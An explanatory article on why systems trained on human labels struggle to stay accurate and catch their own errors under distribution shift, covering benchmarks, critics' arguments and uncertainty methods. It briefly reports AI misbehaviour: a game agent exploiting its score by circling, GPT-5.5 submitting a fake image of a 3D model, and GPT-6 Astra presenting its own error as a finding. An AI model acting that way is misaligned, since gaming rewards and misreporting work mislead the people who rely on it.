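# Self-correction and out-of-distribution robustness in systems trained on human-labelled data

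## Learning from human labels and leaving the training distribution

A machine learning system self-corrects when it detects and fixes an error in its own output. Its out-of-distribution robustness is how accurate it stays on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. Both matter for systems trained on examples, ratings or corrections from people, such as image classifiers, chatbots and driverless cars, because developers deploy them in situations that those people never covered. When a system makes an error in such a situation, nobody may be available to supply the right answer.

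### How a model learns from labels

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Someone collects several thousand photographs and writes "cat" or "dog" against each one. These answers are the labels. The classifier is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it turns the pixel values of a photograph into two output scores, one per class. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

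$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{cat}}}}{e^{s_{\text{cat}}} + e^{s_{\text{dog}}}}$$

If the model gives cat a score of 2.0 and dog a score of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.82 for cat and 0.18 for dog. The model outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.82.

Training compares these probabilities with the label using a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. Here, the loss is 0.20 if the label is "cat" and 1.70 if it is "dog". The training procedure calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss over a batch of photographs, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. The loss measures agreement with what the labeller wrote, not with what the photograph shows, so a mistaken label changes the parameters by the same rule as a correct one.

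The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describe two effects of training classifiers on human labels. Labels are usually "hard", meaning that they assign probability one to a single class even when the labeller was unsure. This pushes the model towards extreme probabilities, so answers it gives with 99% confidence may not be right 99% of the time, as they would be if the model were calibrated. The model's probabilities must also add up to one over the classes on its list, so a model trained on cats and dogs divides all the probability between cat and dog even when shown a photograph of an aeroplane.

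### What people supply

A class name is the simplest form of human supervision. Another form is a demonstration, in which a person performs the task and the recording becomes the training target, such as a driver's steering at each moment or a contractor's written answer to a chatbot question. Training makes the model more likely to do what the person did.

Preference comparisons suit tasks that people find easier to judge than to perform. An annotator reads two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of the annotator choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. This is softmax again, with two answers in place of two classes. Further training makes the system more likely to produce answers that score highly.

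An intervention is a correction that a person makes while the system is running, as when a safety driver takes the wheel or a vet changes a classifier's "dog" to "cat". Interventions happen in situations the system itself got into, including ones a competent demonstrator would have avoided, so they add labels where the system makes mistakes. However, they require a person to be present and paying attention. All four forms are labels in the broad sense of human judgements that serve as training targets.

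Systems vary in how heavily they depend on human labels. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a study of marine species recognition, compares image models across most of this range. ResNet-50, a standard older network, is pretrained on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark collection that labels each picture with one of 1,000 class names. DINOv2 is pretrained on 142 million unlabelled photographs, using a method that presents altered versions of the same picture and favours similar internal representations for them. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which people wrote, but not as classification labels.

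Models pretrained without human labels often still use them in the last step. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports 86.6% accuracy on ImageNet when a single layer is trained on labelled images on top of a frozen DINOv2. CLIP can skip that step by choosing the class name whose text representation is closest to the image's, and one version gets 68.38% this way. Other systems combine several sources of training signal. For example, *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes training that starts with reconstructing images with 75% of their patches missing, then moves to predicting hashtags, and then to matching captions.

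Current language models also learn from a mixture of signals. Much of their training consists of predicting the next piece of text in documents that people wrote for other purposes. Demonstrations and preference comparisons then shape the answers, as do automatic rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. No person judges the individual answers that are rewarded automatically, although people chose the tasks and the tests. Systems therefore depend on human labels to different degrees, and a limit that follows from labels constrains a cat-and-dog classifier more than it constrains a chatbot that practised on checkable problems.

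### Three kinds of shift

The training distribution is the probability distribution over inputs and labels from which the training examples came. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the label. Ordinary testing relies on this distribution even when nobody can write it out, as with photographs of pets. Developers hold back some labelled examples, measure the error rate on them, and use it to estimate the error rate in use. The estimate is sound, up to sampling error, if the examples in use come from the same distribution. If they come from a different one, which is called a distribution shift, the test result no longer guarantees anything about the error rate in use.

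The joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ and as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, which gives a convenient way to sort distribution shifts.

- **Covariate shift:** $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. The training photographs show pets indoors by day, and the owner connects the classifier to a night camera in the garden. The pictures are now grey and grainy, but the right answer for any given picture is what it always was.
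- **Label shift:** $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. The training set was half cats and half dogs, and a kennel adopts the classifier where 95 animals in 100 are dogs. Each dog looks as dogs did before. Yet a blurred picture that used to be an even bet is now a dog with 95% probability, and a classifier that still assumes equal numbers will report too many cats.
- **Semantic shift:** inputs arrive that belong to none of the training classes. A fox walks past the camera, and neither available answer is right.

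Writers use the names for types of distribution shift differently. Valdenegro-Toro's examples of label shift include a case where the right answer for the same input changed, since a cough pointed to a cold before 2020 and to Covid during the pandemic. Real shifts also combine these types and vary in degree. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, illustrates this with a network that recognises forks. A new fork of a familiar design is only just outside the training set. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside it. If the network was trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls in a gap between familiar cases.

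### How much accuracy models lose

A distribution shift can appear even when researchers try hard to prevent one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They drew 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources and reused the original labelling instructions. Every model lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

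The drop in accuracy on the new test sets appears to come from the choice of pictures rather than from a decade of tuning models against the old test sets. If tuning were the cause, the newest models, which had the most of it, should have gained less and less on new pictures. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues had recorded a selection frequency for each ImageNet candidate, meaning the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its class. They drew three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test set, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, fell by 3.2 points at 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points at 0.93.

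Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the 0.73 set was not a fair match for the original, despite the original's similar average of 0.71. A frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, so two sets that match on it can still differ in the underlying quantity. After the researchers took new measurements and corrected for the resulting bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7 ± 1.0 point accuracy drop remained unexplained. The replication is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that classifiers break under imperceptible changes, but it is still good evidence that a reported accuracy depends on how people chose the test pictures.

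Newer models lose less accuracy on the same test. *Xray-Visual Models* reports that DINOv3, which like its predecessor learns its representations without labels, scores 88.4% on the original ImageNet set and 81.4% on the rebuilt one, while the Xray model scores 89.3% and 81.4%. Both rely on a final layer that researchers trained with ImageNet labels. These results are slightly better than the trend Recht and colleagues found in older models, which would put an 89.3% model at about 79% on the new set. On two collections of deliberately difficult pictures, *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the strongest caption-trained models now beat the strongest label-trained ones, although the evaluation protocols differed somewhat. The benchmark itself also has faults. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled pictures from 625 ImageNet classes.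 The measured accuracy of language models with vision rose by up to 10.8 points, while that of the top ImageNet-trained classifier barely changed.

Harsher tests still produce steep drops in accuracy. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a language model to add details to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", generated pictures from the results, and kept the picture that was hardest for a weak classifier. They then added another detail and repeated the search. The dragonfly ended up on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets. Average accuracy for four ImageNet classifiers was 77.0% after one addition, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Generated pictures without the additions lowered accuracy by no more than about 1%, so the use of artificial images does not explain the drop. However, the labels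 were checked by an automatic detector, which accepted 79 pictures in a sample of 699 in which people could not find the object. The pictures were also selected for difficulty, so the figures give little indication of the average loss in ordinary use.

The newest general-purpose models also score lower on shifted data. In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested them on computer-generated visual puzzles such as mazes and counting tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.2% on the standard puzzles and 71.4% on the shifted ones, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 86.1% to 74.7%. The puzzles are shifted relative to the benchmark's own training set, which the researchers used for smaller models, and they include harder puzzles, so difficulty accounts for some of the fall. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly reports that large-scale pretraining has generally made language models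 more robust, but that very long inputs and conversations of many turns still cause problems.

### Staying accurate, noticing an error, repairing it

Staying accurate under shift, noticing a wrong answer, and replacing it with a right one are three separate abilities. Discussions of whether AI "copes" with the unfamiliar often treat them as one. Jaziri and colleagues treat better generalization and the detection of shifts as separate strategies, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that the two are different problems with very different methods. The night camera example shows how unequal these abilities can be.

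Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 night photographs right and reports 99% confidence in every answer. It is robust, but its output doesn't show which five answers are wrong, and it has no procedure for changing an answer.

Suppose another classifier gets only 60 of 100 photographs right. It reports nearly 100% confidence on 20 clear photographs and is right on all of them. On the other 80, it reports about 50% confidence and is right on 40. The reported confidence is useful because it shows the owner which answers to distrust, but the classifier can't use it to correct them. Switching all 80 doubtful answers would still leave only 40 of them right. Knowing for certain that an answer was wrong would be enough to correct it if there were only two classes, because the other class would have to be right. With a thousand classes, or a photograph of something outside the two classes, such as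 a fox, the right answer would still be unknown.

A last classifier also gets 60 of 100 answers right and reports 99% confidence every time, but it has a button that switches its answer to the other class. Pressing the button fixes a wrong answer, but the owner has to spot the error first. If the system switched every answer unprompted, it would get 40 right instead of 60. Self-correction requires the system to both detect and repair its own errors, while robustness only reduces how often correction is needed.

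Detectors vary in how well they work, and the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each case a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The positives are the cases the detector is meant to find, such as wrong answers or inputs from outside the training distribution. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the classifier with 80 doubtful answers, the doubtful group contains every error and two-thirds of the right answers. A random error therefore ties with a random right answer two times in three and outscores it one time in three, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

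The measure does not depend on how common the positives are. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and a good detector flags 9 of them along with a tenth of the 990 right answers. That makes 9 errors among 108 flags, so a person who checked every flag would find a mistake one time in twelve.

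## The argument that such systems cannot correct themselves

A person can correct a system's wrong answers if something flags them and the person knows the right ones. Some researchers think that AI systems trained on human data can't avoid depending on people in this way, at least as engineers build them today. The five premises below reconstruct the argument from writers who stress different parts of it.

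1. *Labels fix a model's behaviour only for situations like the labelled ones.* Models that stayed accurate on inputs far from every labelled example, without anyone adding labels there, would refute this.
2. *Use brings other situations.* This is false for some systems, such as a factory camera that photographs one part under fixed lighting. Refuting it for a chatbot or a car would take deployment records in which new kinds of case stop turning up.
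3. *The model has no reliable internal signal that marks those situations.* The counter-evidence would be a quantity computed from the model alone, such as its confidence, that picked out unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers under shifts nobody had used to tune it. A high AUROC on one well-known benchmark wouldn't be enough.
4. *The model's review of its own answer repeats the error, because the review relies on the same training.* Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 unfamiliar problems right, and its review then fixes 12 wrong answers and spoils 4 right ones. It now has 68 right. Consistent gains like this, with no outside information, would refute the premise.
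5. *People are the only remaining source of correction, and they act after failures and cannot cover everything.* A procedure that corrects errors with no person present, such as a proof checker that rejects a faulty proof until the model finds a sound one, would be a counterexample.

The first premise is plainly true if it means only that labels on indoor photographs don't logically determine what a classifier will output for photographs taken in a garden at night. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that those outputs will often be wrong, and the evidence on that is mixed. The best recent image models lose fairly little accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, while classifiers fail on most of the hardest generated pictures.

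The third and fourth premises concern detection and repair, so refuting one leaves the other standing.

### Armstrong on values

In August 2026, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the two fullest recent statements of the argument. He distinguishes three ways a system can extend what it learned to new situations. In naive generalisation, the system applies its existing categories to new cases. His example is a classifier that learned to recognise wolves from pictures taken in snow and now calls any dog on a light background a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the good judgement comes from them. In explicit generalisation, the system can extend its concepts robustly by itself, and human oversight is helpful but not essential. Armstrong thinks that current systems manage only the first two.

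He proposes to build the third in stages. First, the system should detect when a situation falls outside what its values were trained for, and stop. Nearly every situation is new in some respect, so it should stop only when the novelty matters to the values at stake. Next, it should work out which concepts are relevant to the situation so that it can ask a person a useful question. Finally, it should extend the values correctly with less and less help.

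Armstrong considers language models good at discussing concepts but poor at noticing when a description doesn't fit. He tested this on Claude Fable 5 by disguising an old anecdote. In the original, Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes produces a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a listener grabs a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude spotted the resemblance but said the fellow was human, and suggested a plucked bird as a better counterexample. The test used a single prompt with deliberately misleading wording, and one reader objected that anybody watching the scene would see a chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case, but he expects such descriptions to fail in other cases.

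His most distinctive claim is that values have no ground truth to test against. A system can check a belief about the world by making predictions, and can drop a concept that stops being useful. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the idea of a life force. An AI whose goal is to prevent human suffering can't abandon "suffering" in the same way when its picture of the world changes.

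In simplified notation, the system describes the world with a set of features $F$ and has a goal $U$ defined over them. When experience shows that the features are inadequate, factual learning requires finding better features $F'$. Value generalisation also requires finding a new goal $U'$ over $F'$, and observation doesn't settle which $U'$ is right. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game can discover by trial that circling endlessly earns the most points. More trials will confirm the score, but they won't reveal whether the designers wanted the boat to circle.

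If Armstrong is right, automatic checks could replace people in correcting factual errors but not errors about what people want. One objection is that people's reactions are observable too, so a system could learn to predict what they would approve of. Armstrong answers that people don't yet have settled preferences about situations they have never imagined, and that a capable system could steer them towards whichever answer served its objective. Also, predicting human judgements is different from acting on them, so a model could predict those judgements accurately and still pursue something else.

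This argument does not rule out self-correction in principle. Armstrong is seeking funding for a research programme, preferably a company, to build explicit generalisation. The work would draw partly on his earlier research on concept extrapolation. He expects current designs to continue to lack the ability, but says the programme would become more urgent if they developed it.

### Learning left to engineers

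The other full statement comes from cognitive science. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts. Engineers collect the data, choose the training methods and decide when to move from one to the next. Once deployed, a model learns essentially nothing, and if it doesn't suit its surroundings, people have to build a new one with new data. They argue that a bigger training set can't fix this by itself, because real life always contains rare cases that the set lacks and because the world keeps changing.

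Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns from observation, for instance by predicting the next word of a text or a missing part of an image. It handles huge datasets well, but it cannot select the data it needs next and has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and adjusting to the results, as a toddler learns to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts and a well-specified reward.

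System A's predictions can narrow down what System B has to try, while System B's actions can bring in informative data for System A. At present, engineers fix the order of training in advance. A language model, for example, first learns to predict text and later learns from human ratings. System M, for "meta-control", would take over this job by monitoring signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and using them to switch between observing, acting, planning and replaying memories. The paper compares this with children who look for help when they recognise that they don't understand something. System M therefore depends on the kind of internal warning signal that the third premise rules out for current models.

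To build all three parts together, the authors borrow the distinction between evolution and individual development:

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\ B_0{:}B_K)$$

$$(A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

Here $\phi$ acts as a genetic code. It sets the starting state of Systems A and B and the whole of System M, which then stays fixed. During a simulated lifetime of $K$ steps, M controls how A and B learn from the environment, Env. The function $\mathcal{L}$ scores the whole lifetime, and an outer search adjusts $\phi$ to lower that score. Each lifetime gives the search only one data point, so it would need millions of lifetimes. People would still write the scoring function and design the environments, so human judgement would still enter, but earlier in the process.

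Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and report no implemented system. They say that fully autonomous learning across many domains is "probably decades away". They argue from comparisons with animals and a survey of existing methods, and report no experiment on error correction. Their argument is also about learning, which self-correction doesn't require. If a language model writes a program, the program fails a test and the model rewrites it, the model has corrected an error without any change to its parameters, though it may make the same mistake again later. Dupoux and colleagues do discuss methods that adapt models during use, but regard them as minor variations on a rigid system. Their diagnosis is therefore better support for the claim that models don't retain corrections than for the claim that they can't make them.

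### The reply from scaling

The opposing view is that larger models and wider data have repeatedly removed failures that critics called fundamental, usually without anyone deliberately building in the ability that seemed to be missing. On this view, a model trained on enough different situations learns regularities that hold across them, and these help it in situations that nobody recorded. People also use concepts they learned elsewhere to handle unfamiliar situations, so a model, like a person, doesn't need a label for every case.

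Recent progress gives this reply a good deal of support. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, whose answers no labeller could have supplied beforehand. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) still finds areas where Fable 5.2 falls well behind people, but he writes that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

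Armstrong doubts that such successes reveal general ability. He argues that models master benchmarks by finding the simplest pattern that works, and that their performance then doesn't carry over to the real world. The Remote Labor Index tests this claim fairly directly by using commissioned freelance projects instead of exam questions. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and that the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

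When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, which attempted only 218 of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the original best score. An increase that large on paid projects is hard to reconcile with the claim that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work.

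Changes to the test setup contributed to the rise, along with better models. According to 新智元, the mid-2026 tests added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

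The critic agent poses a problem for the fourth premise, since the Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. However, the critic gets new information by opening files and taking screenshots, so this is not intrinsic self-correction. In the same tests, AI graders calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold and those of Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could have caught it.

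Other tests of real work support Armstrong's argument. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the everyday tasks of a research organisation, from designing graphics to planning projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. It had built its next step on an error it hadn't noticed, much as we would expect from the third and fourth premises.

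Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. They had to remove a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that neither of those newer models met the standard for employees.

Fable 5.2 fell short on 58.7% of the freelance projects. For self-correction, it also matters whether the model gave any warning on those projects, which the automation rate doesn't show. A client could safely use an agent that delivered the good 41.3% and handed back the rest, but would have to check all 240 projects if the agent delivered everything with equal assurance.

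Armstrong also answers the point about rising scores by arguing that once a problem becomes a benchmark, developers can usually modify a system to solve it, and enough extra data brings the test inside the training distribution. Each repair still leaves new unfamiliar cases outside that distribution. He cites driverless cars, which in his view still need human oversight for this reason. Supporters of scaling can reply that the cause of the improvement matters little if errors in use keep getting rarer. This reply is strong where the average result matters most, but weaker where a single unnoticed error could be disastrous.

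Armstrong concedes that both sides can read the record as strong confirmation of their views. One side sees abilities that keep improving until they are good enough, and the other sees a basic defect that developers keep patching. Scores on known types of task can't easily distinguish between these views. A better test would give a system its first task of a type for which its developers had collected no data, and record which errors it caught before anyone pointed them out.

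## Estimating uncertainty

To catch its own errors, a system needs a measure that tends to be higher when its answer is wrong. Armstrong's first stage, in which the system recognises an unfamiliar situation and stops, would need such a measure, and so would the System M that Dupoux and colleagues propose. The third premise is that current models have no reliable measure of this kind. Engineers have devised many candidates, and most work fairly well on data like the training data, but their results on other data are much more mixed.

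### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. If a photograph is so blurred that the animal could be a cat or a small dog, a million more labelled photographs wouldn't settle which it is. The other kind is epistemic uncertainty, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) attributes to limited, biased or incomplete training data. If a sharp photograph shows a hairless cat and the training set contained none, a few labelled hairless cats would remove the doubt. High epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to collect labels or ask an expert, while high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to take a better photograph.

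The class probabilities from one model mix the two kinds. To separate them, engineers can train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The comparison uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes have half each. For an ensemble of $M$ models with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average output $\bar{p}$,

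$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the bracket approximates the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters. This is roughly how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which parameters were right. Two models are enough to show how the formula behaves.

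| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 50% cat | 50% cat | 50% cat | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Certain of opposite answers | 100% cat | 100% dog | 50% cat | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Same error on a dog | 100% cat | 100% cat | 100% cat | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Two models can average 50/50 on a photograph because they are certain of opposite answers or because both are unsure. In the first case, one model must be wrong, and a single label would show which. In the second, the formula treats the uncertainty as coming from the photograph. A user who sees only the average can't tell the two cases apart.

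If both models confidently make the same error, the formula gives zero for every quantity, just as it does when both are confidently right. This can happen easily, because the members of an ensemble learn from the same labels. If every cat in the training set sat on a sofa, all the members may call a dog on a sofa a cat. Disagreement between members shows where the training data is compatible with several answers, so it can miss errors caused by a systematic gap in the data.

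Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in the decomposition and questioned whether the two parts simply add up. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats a complaint that the epistemic term doesn't reach its maximum under complete ignorance. Two models that have learned nothing may both output 50/50, and the formula then counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. The same paper cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators become nearly random when the data are ambiguous. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty collapses in large models, so increasing model size may not help. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) grants that the two kinds often can't be cleanly separated,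 but still uses the measure and reports that it has been useful in practice for choosing what to label next and for finding misclassified inputs.

### Calibration, temperature and ensembles

Calibration is easier to check, because it compares confidence with results. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, calculate it by sorting predictions into ten bins by confidence and taking a weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

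$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in a bin and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives another 40 at 65% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero if it reports 60% confidence on every answer.

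Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy for overconfidence. After training, an engineer divides all the scores by a number $T$ before applying softmax, choosing the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held back from training. With scores of 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog, the confidence in cat is 0.82 at $T = 1$ and 0.68 at $T = 2$. The higher score stays higher, so the answer never changes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence of deep image classifiers. However, $T$ is right only for the kind of data the engineer used to fit it.

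A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting parameters, usually with the examples in different orders. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. Averaging tends to lower confidence where the networks disagree, which is often where they are wrong. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network.

Monte Carlo dropout provides some of the benefit of an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times, and treating the varying outputs like those of an ensemble. The model's prediction for a photograph is stable if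 thirty runs all give about a 90% probability of a cat, and unstable if they range from 20% to 95%. The method needs no extra training, but the varied networks share most of their parameters and therefore many of their errors.

### How the estimates failed under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested these methods on shifted data. In one test, they added blur, noise and other corruptions to ordinary image benchmarks at five levels of severity. As the corruption grew, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on corrupted ones, because the $T$ that suited clean images was too low for them. Deep ensembles generally held up best, although their calibration also worsened with severity.

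In the same year, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf explained mathematically why a classifier may be most confident about the inputs that least resemble its training data. Their paper, *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, concerns networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. A straight path from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the gap between the top two scores normally grows in proportion to the distance travelled. In a classifier that chooses between cat and dog, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Confidence therefore approaches 100% in almost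 every direction, whatever the input is.

The theorem shows that nothing in the ordinary training of such networks makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. It doesn't show that any particular classifier fails on any particular photograph, because pixel values have a maximum and so no photograph is infinitely far away. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the desired behaviour with a small model fitted to part of a sine curve, whose estimated uncertainty grows outside the range it was fitted to. He also shows that this behaviour carries over unevenly to images. A network trained on handwritten digits with Monte Carlo dropout assigned very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing and quite high uncertainty to some digits.

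### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It doesn't improve the classifier's own uncertainty estimates, but it works with any classifier, however badly calibrated.

Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled photographs that the classifier didn't train on. For each one, she calculates an error score, which is one minus the probability the classifier gave the right class. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which is 0.7. For a new photograph, the system outputs every class with a score of at most 0.7, meaning a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives 82% to cat and 18% to dog, the set is {cat}. If it gives 55% and 45%, the set is {cat, dog}, so a user can see the uncertainty and act on it.

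With $n$ labelled examples and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X_{\text{new}})$ is the output set. The proof takes a few lines. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore lands in the first 90 places with a probability of 90%, and whenever it does, the set contains the right answer.

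That step requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling all 100 examples would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Switching to a garden camera at night breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. If a tenth of the photographs were taken at night, the sets could contain the right answer for 99% of the day photographs and 9% of the night ones, and total coverage would still be 90%.

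*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantee to covariate shift, such as the move to the night camera. Each labelled example gets a weight $w(x)$, equal to how common such inputs are in use divided by how common they were in the labelled set. Suppose 90 of 100 labelled photographs show daytime and 10 show night, while the camera will now record equal numbers of each. A day photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night photograph gets 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each night score counts nine times as much as a day score. The threshold becomes the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of a total that includes the new photograph's weight.

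With correct weights, coverage returns to at least 90%. Under covariate shift, a system can adjust its own uncertainty estimates without new labels, because unlabelled pictures from the new camera are enough to estimate how the mix has changed. But reweighting fails if the labelled set contains no night photographs, because there are none to give more weight to. If it contains only two or three, the result depends on very little evidence, and the prediction sets may grow until they include almost every label. Reweighting also can't help with semantic shift, such as the passing fox.

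### Confidence from a language model

The probability a language model assigns to an exact sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence is true, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". Another, called P(True), is to ask the model whether a given answer is correct and measure the probability it assigns to "true" as the next word.

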